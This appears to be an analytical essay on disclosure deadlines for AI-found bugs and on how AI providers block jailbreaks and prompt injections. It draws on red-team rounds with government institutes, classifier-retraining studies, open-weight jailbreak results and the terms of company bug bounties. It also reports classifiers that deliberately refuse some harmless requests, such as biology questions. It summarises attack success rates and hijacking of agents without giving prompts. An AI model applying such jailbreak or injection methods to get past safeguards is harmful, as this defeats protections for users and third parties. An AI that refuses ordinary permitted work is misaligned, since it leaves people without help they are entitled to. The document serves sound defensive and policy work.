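Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a vendor that is making progress ask to extend the deadline by 14 days, or by seven if attackers are already using the bug. The company will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for fixes that require a change to a technical standard. It also aims to warn everyone affected before publishing a vulnerability pattern found in many projects.

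Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a bug's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Anthropic allows less time for serious bugs and usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a bug "medium" can gain 15 days. Project Zero's Silvanovich rejects severity-based deadlines because severity measures how much damage a bug can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. However, her team reports only bugs it considers substantial, which makes a single deadline easier to defend.

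Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the shorter deadline. AI models can now help write fixes, so vendors should need less time. And when one model can find a bug, someone running another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so a report won't stay private for 90 days. Anthropic does not apply either argument to reports about Claude, because this policy does not generally cover reports that outside researchers send to the company.

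Anthropic had not always kept to the old deadline. Some of its high- and critical-severity reports were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and in November it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. A deadline that passes without publication gives the finder little leverage, so the new deadline's effect will depend on whether Anthropic keeps to it.

Anthropic reveals less in the meantime than Project Zero does. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a bug, its public ledger shows only a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the full report that can't be used to reconstruct it. Once Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the bug's status and severity. The project's name appears only when the window closes, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the report. This keeps the bug secret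 better than an early notice would, but it gives no warning to companies that use the software.

OpenAI has not settled on a deadline. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that in October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical bugs in widely used software, with maintainers deciding who learns of a bug first. It also asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should last.

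### From patch to attack in minutes

Project Zero used to add 30 days after a patch, on the assumption that attackers would need time to work out what the patch had fixed. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and therefore where the mistake was. Project Zero had long treated a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the bug, but skilled people still needed days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack.

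The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, used a language model to build a working attack in 30 minutes from the changes in security patches. The patches were for React, a widely used tool for building websites. This was one test by an experienced researcher, and it doesn't show how long a typical patch would take.

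Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, and his colleagues shared a fix publicly for discussion. About ten minutes later, a website began receiving requests that probed for the bug, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). The timing suggests that automated systems were watching for new fixes, although a probe isn't a successful break-in.

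Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could discover the exploit when he told them only roughly what it was about (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). This casts some doubt on Willis's 2025 expectation that early notices naming a vendor and a product would not materially help an attacker. A product name is a much weaker hint than a description of the bug, but it tells an attacker with a capable model where to start looking.

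Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect approximation. If so, withholding details for a month after the patch protects almost nobody and may make users feel safer than they are. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch, so that users can install it before the full details of the attack are public. Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about how much a detailed write-up reveals beyond the patch itself.

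Faster attacks are also a reason not to publish before a patch exists. Project Zero used to defend doing so partly by arguing that its reports were far from usable attacks, and that anyone able to finish the work could have found a bug without help. But the models that help attackers turn patches into attacks more quickly should also help them use reports this way. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so her team is lowering the deadline in steps.

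### How often does somebody else find the same bug?

The evidence that rediscovery has become common comes from individual cases. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. That count excludes anyone who found the flaw but didn't report it.

Secrecy failed faster for a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim, its finder, had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of bug published it, before any distributor had a patch ready, according to The Decoder. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. In another case, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in the PHP programming language. A second firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and reported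 it rather than exploiting it.

None of this shows how often bugs are independently rediscovered. People tell stories about collisions because they are striking, but not about bugs that stay secret for 90 days. If the online store's bug were typical, even a 30-day window would be far too long, but a flaw that makes goods free is easier to notice than most. Anthropic says that it sees more rediscovery as models improve, and Project Zero considers the risk higher than before, but neither has published figures. There is good evidence that rediscovery is becoming more common, but it is not known whether the typical bug now stays private for a week or for six months.

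Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, takes the argument furthest. When he led security for the Go programming language, he taught new colleagues that they owed researchers a prompt answer in return for their insight and for keeping the bugs confidential. He now thinks both have lost much of their value, because attackers and maintainers can use a model to find the same bugs. In his view, the scarce resource is the ability to tell which findings are real.

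### The people who have to write the patches

That scarcity is a reason not to shorten deadlines. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he describes reports that are easy to generate, often duplicate one another and rarely include a fix. Deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability takes him hours to days, but fixing a confirmed bug is usually quick.

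This weakens Anthropic's first reason. A model that writes patches speeds up the part of the job that was already short, while the number of reports makes the rest take longer. Six weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic had counted more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, with analysis still under way, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

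Finders can do some of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic says that people generally review its findings before it sends them, that it includes a patch where it can, and that it tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. A maintainer who hears from several such finders at once still has several deadlines to meet.

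Vendors raised two further objections when Project Zero consulted them. They said that a tight deadline encourages them to fix bugs that have deadlines before worse bugs that don't, and that vendors that can't meet it may stop trying. Silvanovich's answer was the gradual timetable, which gives vendors until 2028 to prepare for a 30-day deadline. Not every finder is moving to shorter deadlines. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which the security firm revised in March 2026, still allows 120 days.

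### Where a model-level flaw does not fit

All these deadlines are based on the assumption that a vendor can produce a patch if it works hard enough. That is why they are fair, since the vendor can avoid the penalty of publication by finishing the patch in time. But a provider may work hard on a jailbreak for 90 days and have only a classifier that blocks most versions of it. Publication on day 90 would then penalise the provider for failing to do something it may not be able to do, and users would have no update that removes the danger.

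The deadlines are also based on the assumption that users install the patch. When a provider runs a model on its own computers, it can change the model or its classifiers for everyone at once, so the 30 days that Anthropic allows after a patch would have little purpose. Attackers also have no published patch to study, which removes one of the main arguments for shorter deadlines, although they can still test their old prompts against the new safeguards. By contrast, anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Its maker can release a better version but can't make anyone use it, and old copies stay vulnerable however long the reporter waits.

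A third assumption is that one vendor is responsible. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen sharing cause leaks and delay patches. That works when a single company can fix the bug for everyone. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, publishing it at a deadline agreed with one of them will expose the other four. The nearest software precedent is Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero allowed 216 days for them, the longest of the ten exceptions it had listed by July 2025.

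Finally, if a deadline depends on a patch, somebody has to decide when the bug is fixed. Silvanovich says this was always hard for code that vendors keep on their own computers, and took repeated exchanges with them. Her team will still track fixes, but its publication date no longer depends on them. "Full X" is easier to apply to a model than 90+30 was because it needs only the date of the report, though the deadline can pass while the jailbreak still works.

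## Can a flaw in a model be fixed, and how fast?

Providers can usually block a reported jailbreak, often within days, but they seldom remove the weakness that made it possible. Their options range from banning one user's account to withdrawing the model for everyone.

### From banning an account to withdrawing the model

The quickest response is to ban the people using the jailbreak. A ban stops them until they open new accounts, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who knows it, and the provider first has to notice the misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although the policy hurts its relations with customers.

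Bans work best against someone who is still developing a jailbreak, because failed attempts alert the provider. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes months of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Towards the end, the testers could not find a universal jailbreak without triggering many warnings. OpenAI had switched off bans for them, but it would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one.

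A provider can also change the model's standing instructions, for example by adding a warning about a certain kind of request. The change reaches every user as soon as the provider has tested the new wording, which can take only hours. But the wording stays the same until somebody edits it, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) points out that attackers can write new prompts to get around fixed instructions.

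Retraining a safety classifier takes longer. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, needed 16 to 24 hours for each new threat. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more careful revision that took several weeks. A retrained classifier blocks requests that resemble its training examples. The model behind it has not changed, so a request that looks different enough may still get a harmful answer.

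A provider can respond to prompt injection by restricting a product feature, such as an assistant's ability to send email. This limits the damage at once if the feature has an off switch, but honest users lose the feature, and the model will still follow hidden instructions. Repairing the feature takes longer than switching it off. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a prompt injection, they let an attacker control that computer and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

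Other product repairs at OpenAI have taken days or weeks. SecurityWeek reports that the company learned of a flaw called AgentForger on 4 June 2026 and fixed it on 8 June. The security firm Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. These were product-level flaws, so their repair times are little guide to how long it would take to stop the underlying model from following hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes that as a continuing task in which automated attackers look for new injections against the company's browser agent so that engineers can patch them.

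Further training changes the behaviour of the model itself, so it can still help when a jailbreak gets past the classifier. But it is expensive and can alter behaviour unrelated to the flaw. The provider also has to test the whole model again, so this kind of fix probably takes weeks or months, and users may receive it only with the next version.

Withdrawing a model is the last resort because it blocks every use, harmful or not, but it can be very fast. Anthropic received the US government's order on Fable 5 at 5:21 pm and announced the shutdown the same day. After a withdrawal, an attacker can still move to another company's model. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, providers would have to stop releasing new models.

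### Thresholds and safety margins

Of these fixes, providers describe retraining the classifier in the most detail. A classifier estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a programmer's question about a faulty login page scores 45 and a request for attack code, disguised as a similar question, scores 55. A threshold of 60 lets both through, while lowering it to 50 blocks only the request for attack code. Lowering it to 40 would also block a better-disguised request that scored 48, but it would block the programmer's question too.

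Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four groups. Anthropic aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professionals do, such as developing exploits. It aims to allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, falls between these and contains most of the safety margin. Anthropic would like to allow much of this work but still blocks a large share.

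The margin also makes some jailbreaks less dangerous. A prompt that only slightly fools the classifier may release an answer from inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm, while the dangerous material stays blocked. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as minor in this way.

Blocking a jailbreak tends to increase false refusals because jailbreaks usually make harmful requests look ordinary. A classifier trained to block the disguised requests also becomes more likely to flag the ordinary requests they resemble. Anthropic trained a classifier after the report that led to Fable 5's suspension. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

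Retraining a classifier on better examples can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, whereas moving its threshold reduces one at the expense of the other. Ming and colleagues report that when Sangfor retrained its classifier on requests for help with gambling, the share of harmful requests it caught rose from 43% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%. The old classifier had caught 97% of harmful requests that used one new jailbreak technique, but only because it blocked most requests written in that style, including 67% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut the share of harmless requests blocked to under 2% without letting more harmful ones through. Half of the new training examples were harmless, and many of those closely resembled the harmful ones, so the classifier had to learn the difference in intent.

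Working out which questions to allow can take much longer than blocking a whole subject. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful biology, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The update, announced on 7 August, reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still would not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design.

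A provider in a hurry can therefore close a gap by blocking too much, then spend weeks working out what to allow again. People worried about misuse would say the fix took one day, while biologists whose legitimate requests were blocked would say it took two months.

### How much of an attack has to stop working?

CSET predicted in an early study that patches for machine-learning systems would often close only part of a security hole, and would be expensive or considerably reduce performance. Anthropic's classifiers for protecting Claude support the first part of that prediction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

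An attacker can keep trying, so a 4.4% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 1% per attempt, the chance would be about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a good method may work nearly every time and a bad one never. Still, the calculation shows why blocking most attempts isn't enough unless the provider also notices the failed attempts and bans the person making them.

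A single successful jailbreak may not give the attacker much. Some of the jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's first classifiers also made the model less capable, cutting its score on a difficult science test from 74% to as low as 32%. Others reduced its capability less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of it.

Testing showed that the first classifiers were still vulnerable to two broad types of attack, partly because they checked questions and answers separately. Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that checks both together, which cut successful attempts by more than half but increased computation by 50%. To reduce this, the company added a lightweight first check that uses signals from inside the model and passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. The combined system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless questions.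 In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The repair is still partial, as CSET expected, but it now requires far less computation.

### Blocking variants of a known jailbreak

A classifier that blocks the exact prompts in a report may miss the same idea in different words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. They gave each defence one successful example from each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the team retrained a classifier on these and harmless requests.

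The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which stood in for attackers adapting to the new defence, by a factor of more than 15. The team adjusted the threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests close to their earlier level, and these refusals rose only slightly. A simpler defence, which filtered out attacks using text patterns written by a language model, did well on the original strategies but much worse on the altered versions.

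This was a laboratory test on models that are now old, using attacks from published research. It also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder among millions of conversations than in an experiment. The provider has no example to imitate if nobody notices or reports the first one.

Later work supports the main result and shows where it fails. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing classifiers could block as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind they had not seen in training. Its own classifier detects unusual inputs and learns from them, and it reached 100% on the test attacks after a median of two updates. When Ming and colleagues tried the same system on a new kind of misinformation, it scored 19 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms, while their own system scored 99. The misinformation looked like ordinary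 text, so AdaptiveGuard did not flag it as unusual and could not learn from it.

Sangfor's system provides the best evidence on speed because it protects paying customers. Staff take about two hours to confirm and describe a threat, then other AI models write roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless examples in five hours. Checking the examples takes three more hours, and training takes about six. Two of the six threats the study followed closely needed another round of training, which added eight hours. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and could still stop earlier ones. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

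Some of the study's authors work for Sangfor. The classifier is small and handles only single requests or exchanges, so these times may not apply to a provider that has to follow a long conversation or a model operating a computer for hours. Sangfor still reviews each release, which can delay an update after training.

### Repeated rounds with government testers

The two government institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 is a better guide to fixing flaws in the most capable models. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May until the company released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. The institute attacked a version of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again.

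UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. In several cases harmful text could enter or leave the system unchecked, and OpenAI fixed this by changing the product's configuration. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI does not say how long each repair took, but the weekly rhythm suggests that many took days or weeks, not months.

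Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process, with daily contact at critical times. The company patched some weaknesses one by one. For one universal jailbreak, it decided that blocking the particular attack wouldn't be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. A reporter who set a deadline for that jailbreak could have received a patch for the specific prompts long before the redesign was ready, and either could fairly be called a fix.

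Testing in 2026 shows that a new jailbreak can quickly follow a repair. UK AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release. OpenAI reproduced and blocked them, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety report.

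Models are nevertheless getting harder to jailbreak. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. Several hours of work won't stop a skilled and determined group, but it may put off a casual user and gives the provider more time to notice the attempts.

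### Is this quick work or long-term work?

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues and Sangfor's experience both support this claim. A provider that already has a classifier, a way to generate training examples and staff to check the result can block a known technique in a day or two.

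Building those safeguards takes much longer. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that Gleave leads, tested four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which is close to how Google describes the work.

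FAR.AI concludes instead that stronger security is now a choice, because a defence already exists for every weakness it found. But it built its attacks by recombining known techniques, so defences against them were likely to exist already. The test can't show how quickly a provider could stop a new technique, and UK AISI's experts did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release. Still, Gemini's result suggests that some of the remaining work is ordinary engineering that Google's competitors have already done.

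The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Gleave as fairly pessimistic about effective defences until recently, but he has changed his mind as they improved. In 2025 FAR.AI wrote in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that many of the problems it found still had no technical solution, although OpenAI had closed one complete bypass of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before release.

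Some jailbreaks will still be slow to fix. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets the company give a higher severity rating to a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch. Such a jailbreak might rely on an ability that legitimate users need, so the provider can't train that ability away.

Google is therefore right about what it takes to make a model resistant to jailbreaks in general, but that isn't a good reason to refuse individual reports. A provider can block the reported technique within a week and use the report as training data for the longer project of making the model more resistant overall. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that AI companies decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a finding.

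### Open-weight models

Almost everything above depends on the provider running the model. The maker of an open-weight model can't update downloaded copies or ban the people who use them, and those users can remove any safeguards that came with the files.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused every dangerous request made directly. With three simple jailbreaks, the model gave harmful answers in 98% to 100% of cases and remained almost as capable as before. One of the three had been posted on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked on the new version without any changes.

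The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier at any time. DeepSeek could therefore have stopped the old jailbreak either when it trained the new model or while it ran the service, but the jailbreak still worked. The company has neither opportunity with a copy on someone else's computer.

Companies that run their own copies of the model can still protect their customers. They can place a classifier in front of the model, or change its internal activity as it answers to make it more likely to refuse. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of changing internal activity. They collected 50 harmful requests that a model had answered, and for each one wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless requests with similar wording or structure. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, with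 a standard test of general knowledge in the last column.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |

AST pushes the model towards refusal on every request, and it blocked most of the harmless ones too. The other methods adjust the push for each request and did less damage. With CAST, the model's general knowledge score fell by only half a point, but the model stopped answering more than a fifth of the similar harmless requests. A company that relied on the general knowledge score to check its fix would have thought the patch harmless.

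Someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't install these patches, so the maker's best opportunity to act is before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak exposes less of it. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked in open-weight protein models and had little effect on their other abilities, but that users could undo it with further training.

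According to Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI tells the developer about a flaw when a patch is possible, and shares unpatched or unpatchable flaws with the wider community so that others can decide how to protect themselves.

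## Which reports do AI companies accept, and on what terms?

A provider can often block a jailbreak within days of learning about it, but more than a third of AI companies have no public channel for outsiders to report one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the names from nine lists of AI products published by the market research firm Gartner, counting each company once. The sample includes companies that make large models, companies that build apps on them and sellers of machine-learning tools, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website.

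For each vendor, the team checked the main bug bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list security contacts, search results and the company's own site. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a jailbreak probably wouldn't have found those either.

### What 264 companies accept

Ninety-six of the vendors, or 36%, had no reporting channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them, and most of the rest gave only an email address or similar contact. Data-science platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel, compared with only 8% of companies that make models.

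Most of the existing channels are for ordinary software flaws. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, although about half of the model makers did. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies accept or exclude each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
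| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, and only 11 policies take any position on jailbreaks. Still, vendors clearly prefer reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as one customer reading another's data, to reports of flaws that affect only what the model writes. Whether a vendor accepts a report may therefore depend on how the reporter describes the flaw. Vendors are more likely to accept a prompt injection that forwards a victim's email if the report describes it as unauthorised access to data than if it describes it as a way to make a model misbehave.

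Eight vendors excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable security impact, and seven because they regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true of many jailbreaks, but the user might still use the answer to harm other people.

Five vendors objected that they could not reproduce such flaws reliably. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the same input can produce different answers even when nothing else has changed. If a reported attack fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

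Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups by attitude. They called 46 vendors "proactive" for saying which AI flaws they want reported or offering another place to send them. Another 115 were "silent", with a channel that doesn't mention AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive", made up of the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright, such as Tripadvisor.

These labels are a poor guide to what happens to a particular report. Google and Meta are among the nine most active supporters of AI reports, yet both exclude jailbreaks. Cursor, a coding assistant company, is in the silent group, but it has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let attackers run code on a user's computer and published an advisory. The study also lacked access to private bounty programmes.

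The policies are a poor match for the harms that reach the press. In a public database of AI incidents, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accept reports of them. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of visible harms and understates the share of break-ins that get little publicity. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least record these problems and watch for trends, but do not ask them to pay for every offensive answer.

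When an app runs on another company's model, the app's maker may be unable to fix a flaw in the model, and the person reporting the flaw may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues want app makers either to forward such reports or to name their supplier and link to its policy.

### The terms at six large companies

AI companies have only recently begun paying for jailbreaks. In August 2024, no tech company had a formal programme that paid independent researchers for safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic began testing one that month, by invitation only, and OpenAI later ran one for biological risks.

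The table compares the main reporting channels at six companies. Most of the terms date from 2026, except Microsoft's (December 2024), Google's (October 2025) and OpenAI's for software flaws (November 2025). A dash means the answer is unclear.

| Company and channel | Are jailbreaks accepted? | Is an NDA required? | May the reporter publish? | May the reporter tell other companies? | Is a reply promised? |
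|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software bounty | No, but there is an email address for them | No | Yes, once Anthropic confirms the timing in writing | Yes, if their services have a similar flaw | Within 3 business days |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | — | — |
| Anthropic, cyber channel for Fable 5 | Yes, from anyone | No | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes | — |
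| OpenAI, software flaws | No | None stated | Yes, after a fix and at a coordinated time | — | Aims for 3 business days |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No, but prompt injections are | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with consent | — | — |
| Google | No, only through feedback tools in the product | — | Accepted flaws only, under coordinated disclosure | — | Not for feedback |
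| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Technical vulnerabilities only | — | — | — | — |
| Meta | No | — | — | — | — |
| SpaceXAI | By email | None stated | — | — | No |

No company in the table promises to fix a jailbreak by a certain date or to let the reporter publish after a fixed number of days.

### Anthropic's separate channels

Anthropic's terms depend on the kind of flaw reported. For software flaws, Anthropic runs a public bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies. Under the bounty's May 2026 rules, reporters may not tell the public or any third party about a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. That same month, Anthropic merged a separate programme for software reports into the bounty.

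The written-confirmation rule is stricter than the one Anthropic applies to other companies. When Claude finds a bug in someone else's software, Anthropic publishes after a fixed window, normally even if there is no patch. A researcher who finds a bug in Anthropic's software must wait for permission, and the rules set no deadline for giving it.

Reports of biological jailbreaks have much tighter terms. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, researchers apply to join and sign an NDA. They receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its classifiers switched on. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the questions, and grades the answers against an internal rubric.

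Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, other participants' names or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit.

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research-training programme MATS, and Gleave criticise these terms, writing that a researcher who is rejected from the bounties or won't sign an NDA has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly. That overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page in January 2026 offered a form for reporting universal jailbreaks for biological threats without joining the bounty. But Anthropic doesn't promise a reply or a reward on that page, or explain whether someone who uses the form may publish later.

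The channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is the most open of the three. Anthropic set it up after the US government's order forced the model offline. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected providers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

Suppose one technique gets a model to help with both biological weapons and hacking. A researcher who submits it to the biological bounty has to keep it secret indefinitely, but one who submits it to the cyber channel can eventually publish. Signing the biological bounty's NDA first would probably rule out the cyber channel, so the researcher should choose between them before submitting anything.

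Other jailbreaks, such as one that obtains help with fraud, fit neither specialised programme. Anthropic asks people to email these, but its software bounty policy lists the model bounty's address, while its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists a general address for user safety. In both policies, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the promise appears in rules written for software flaws. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), one researcher says that Anthropic did not answer his emails about jailbreaks.

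### OpenAI's two safety bounties

OpenAI also separates biological jailbreaks from other AI flaws. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time.

The 50% rule gives OpenAI's staff something they can check, which addresses Google's complaint about unreliable reports. But it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If an injection worked on one assistant in five, a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people's assistants could expect to hijack about 200.

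Jailbreaks are outside this programme. OpenAI may still reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them. Someone with a jailbreak that produces a dangerous answer might report it on these grounds, but can't know in advance whether OpenAI will accept it.

OpenAI's biological bounty began as a series of short campaigns. In July 2026, OpenAI made it a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants need to find one universal jailbreak that passes a set biosafety challenge. In the preceding round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a single prompt had to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. The NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so it would also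 apply to a jailbreak that answered only three questions and earned nothing.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

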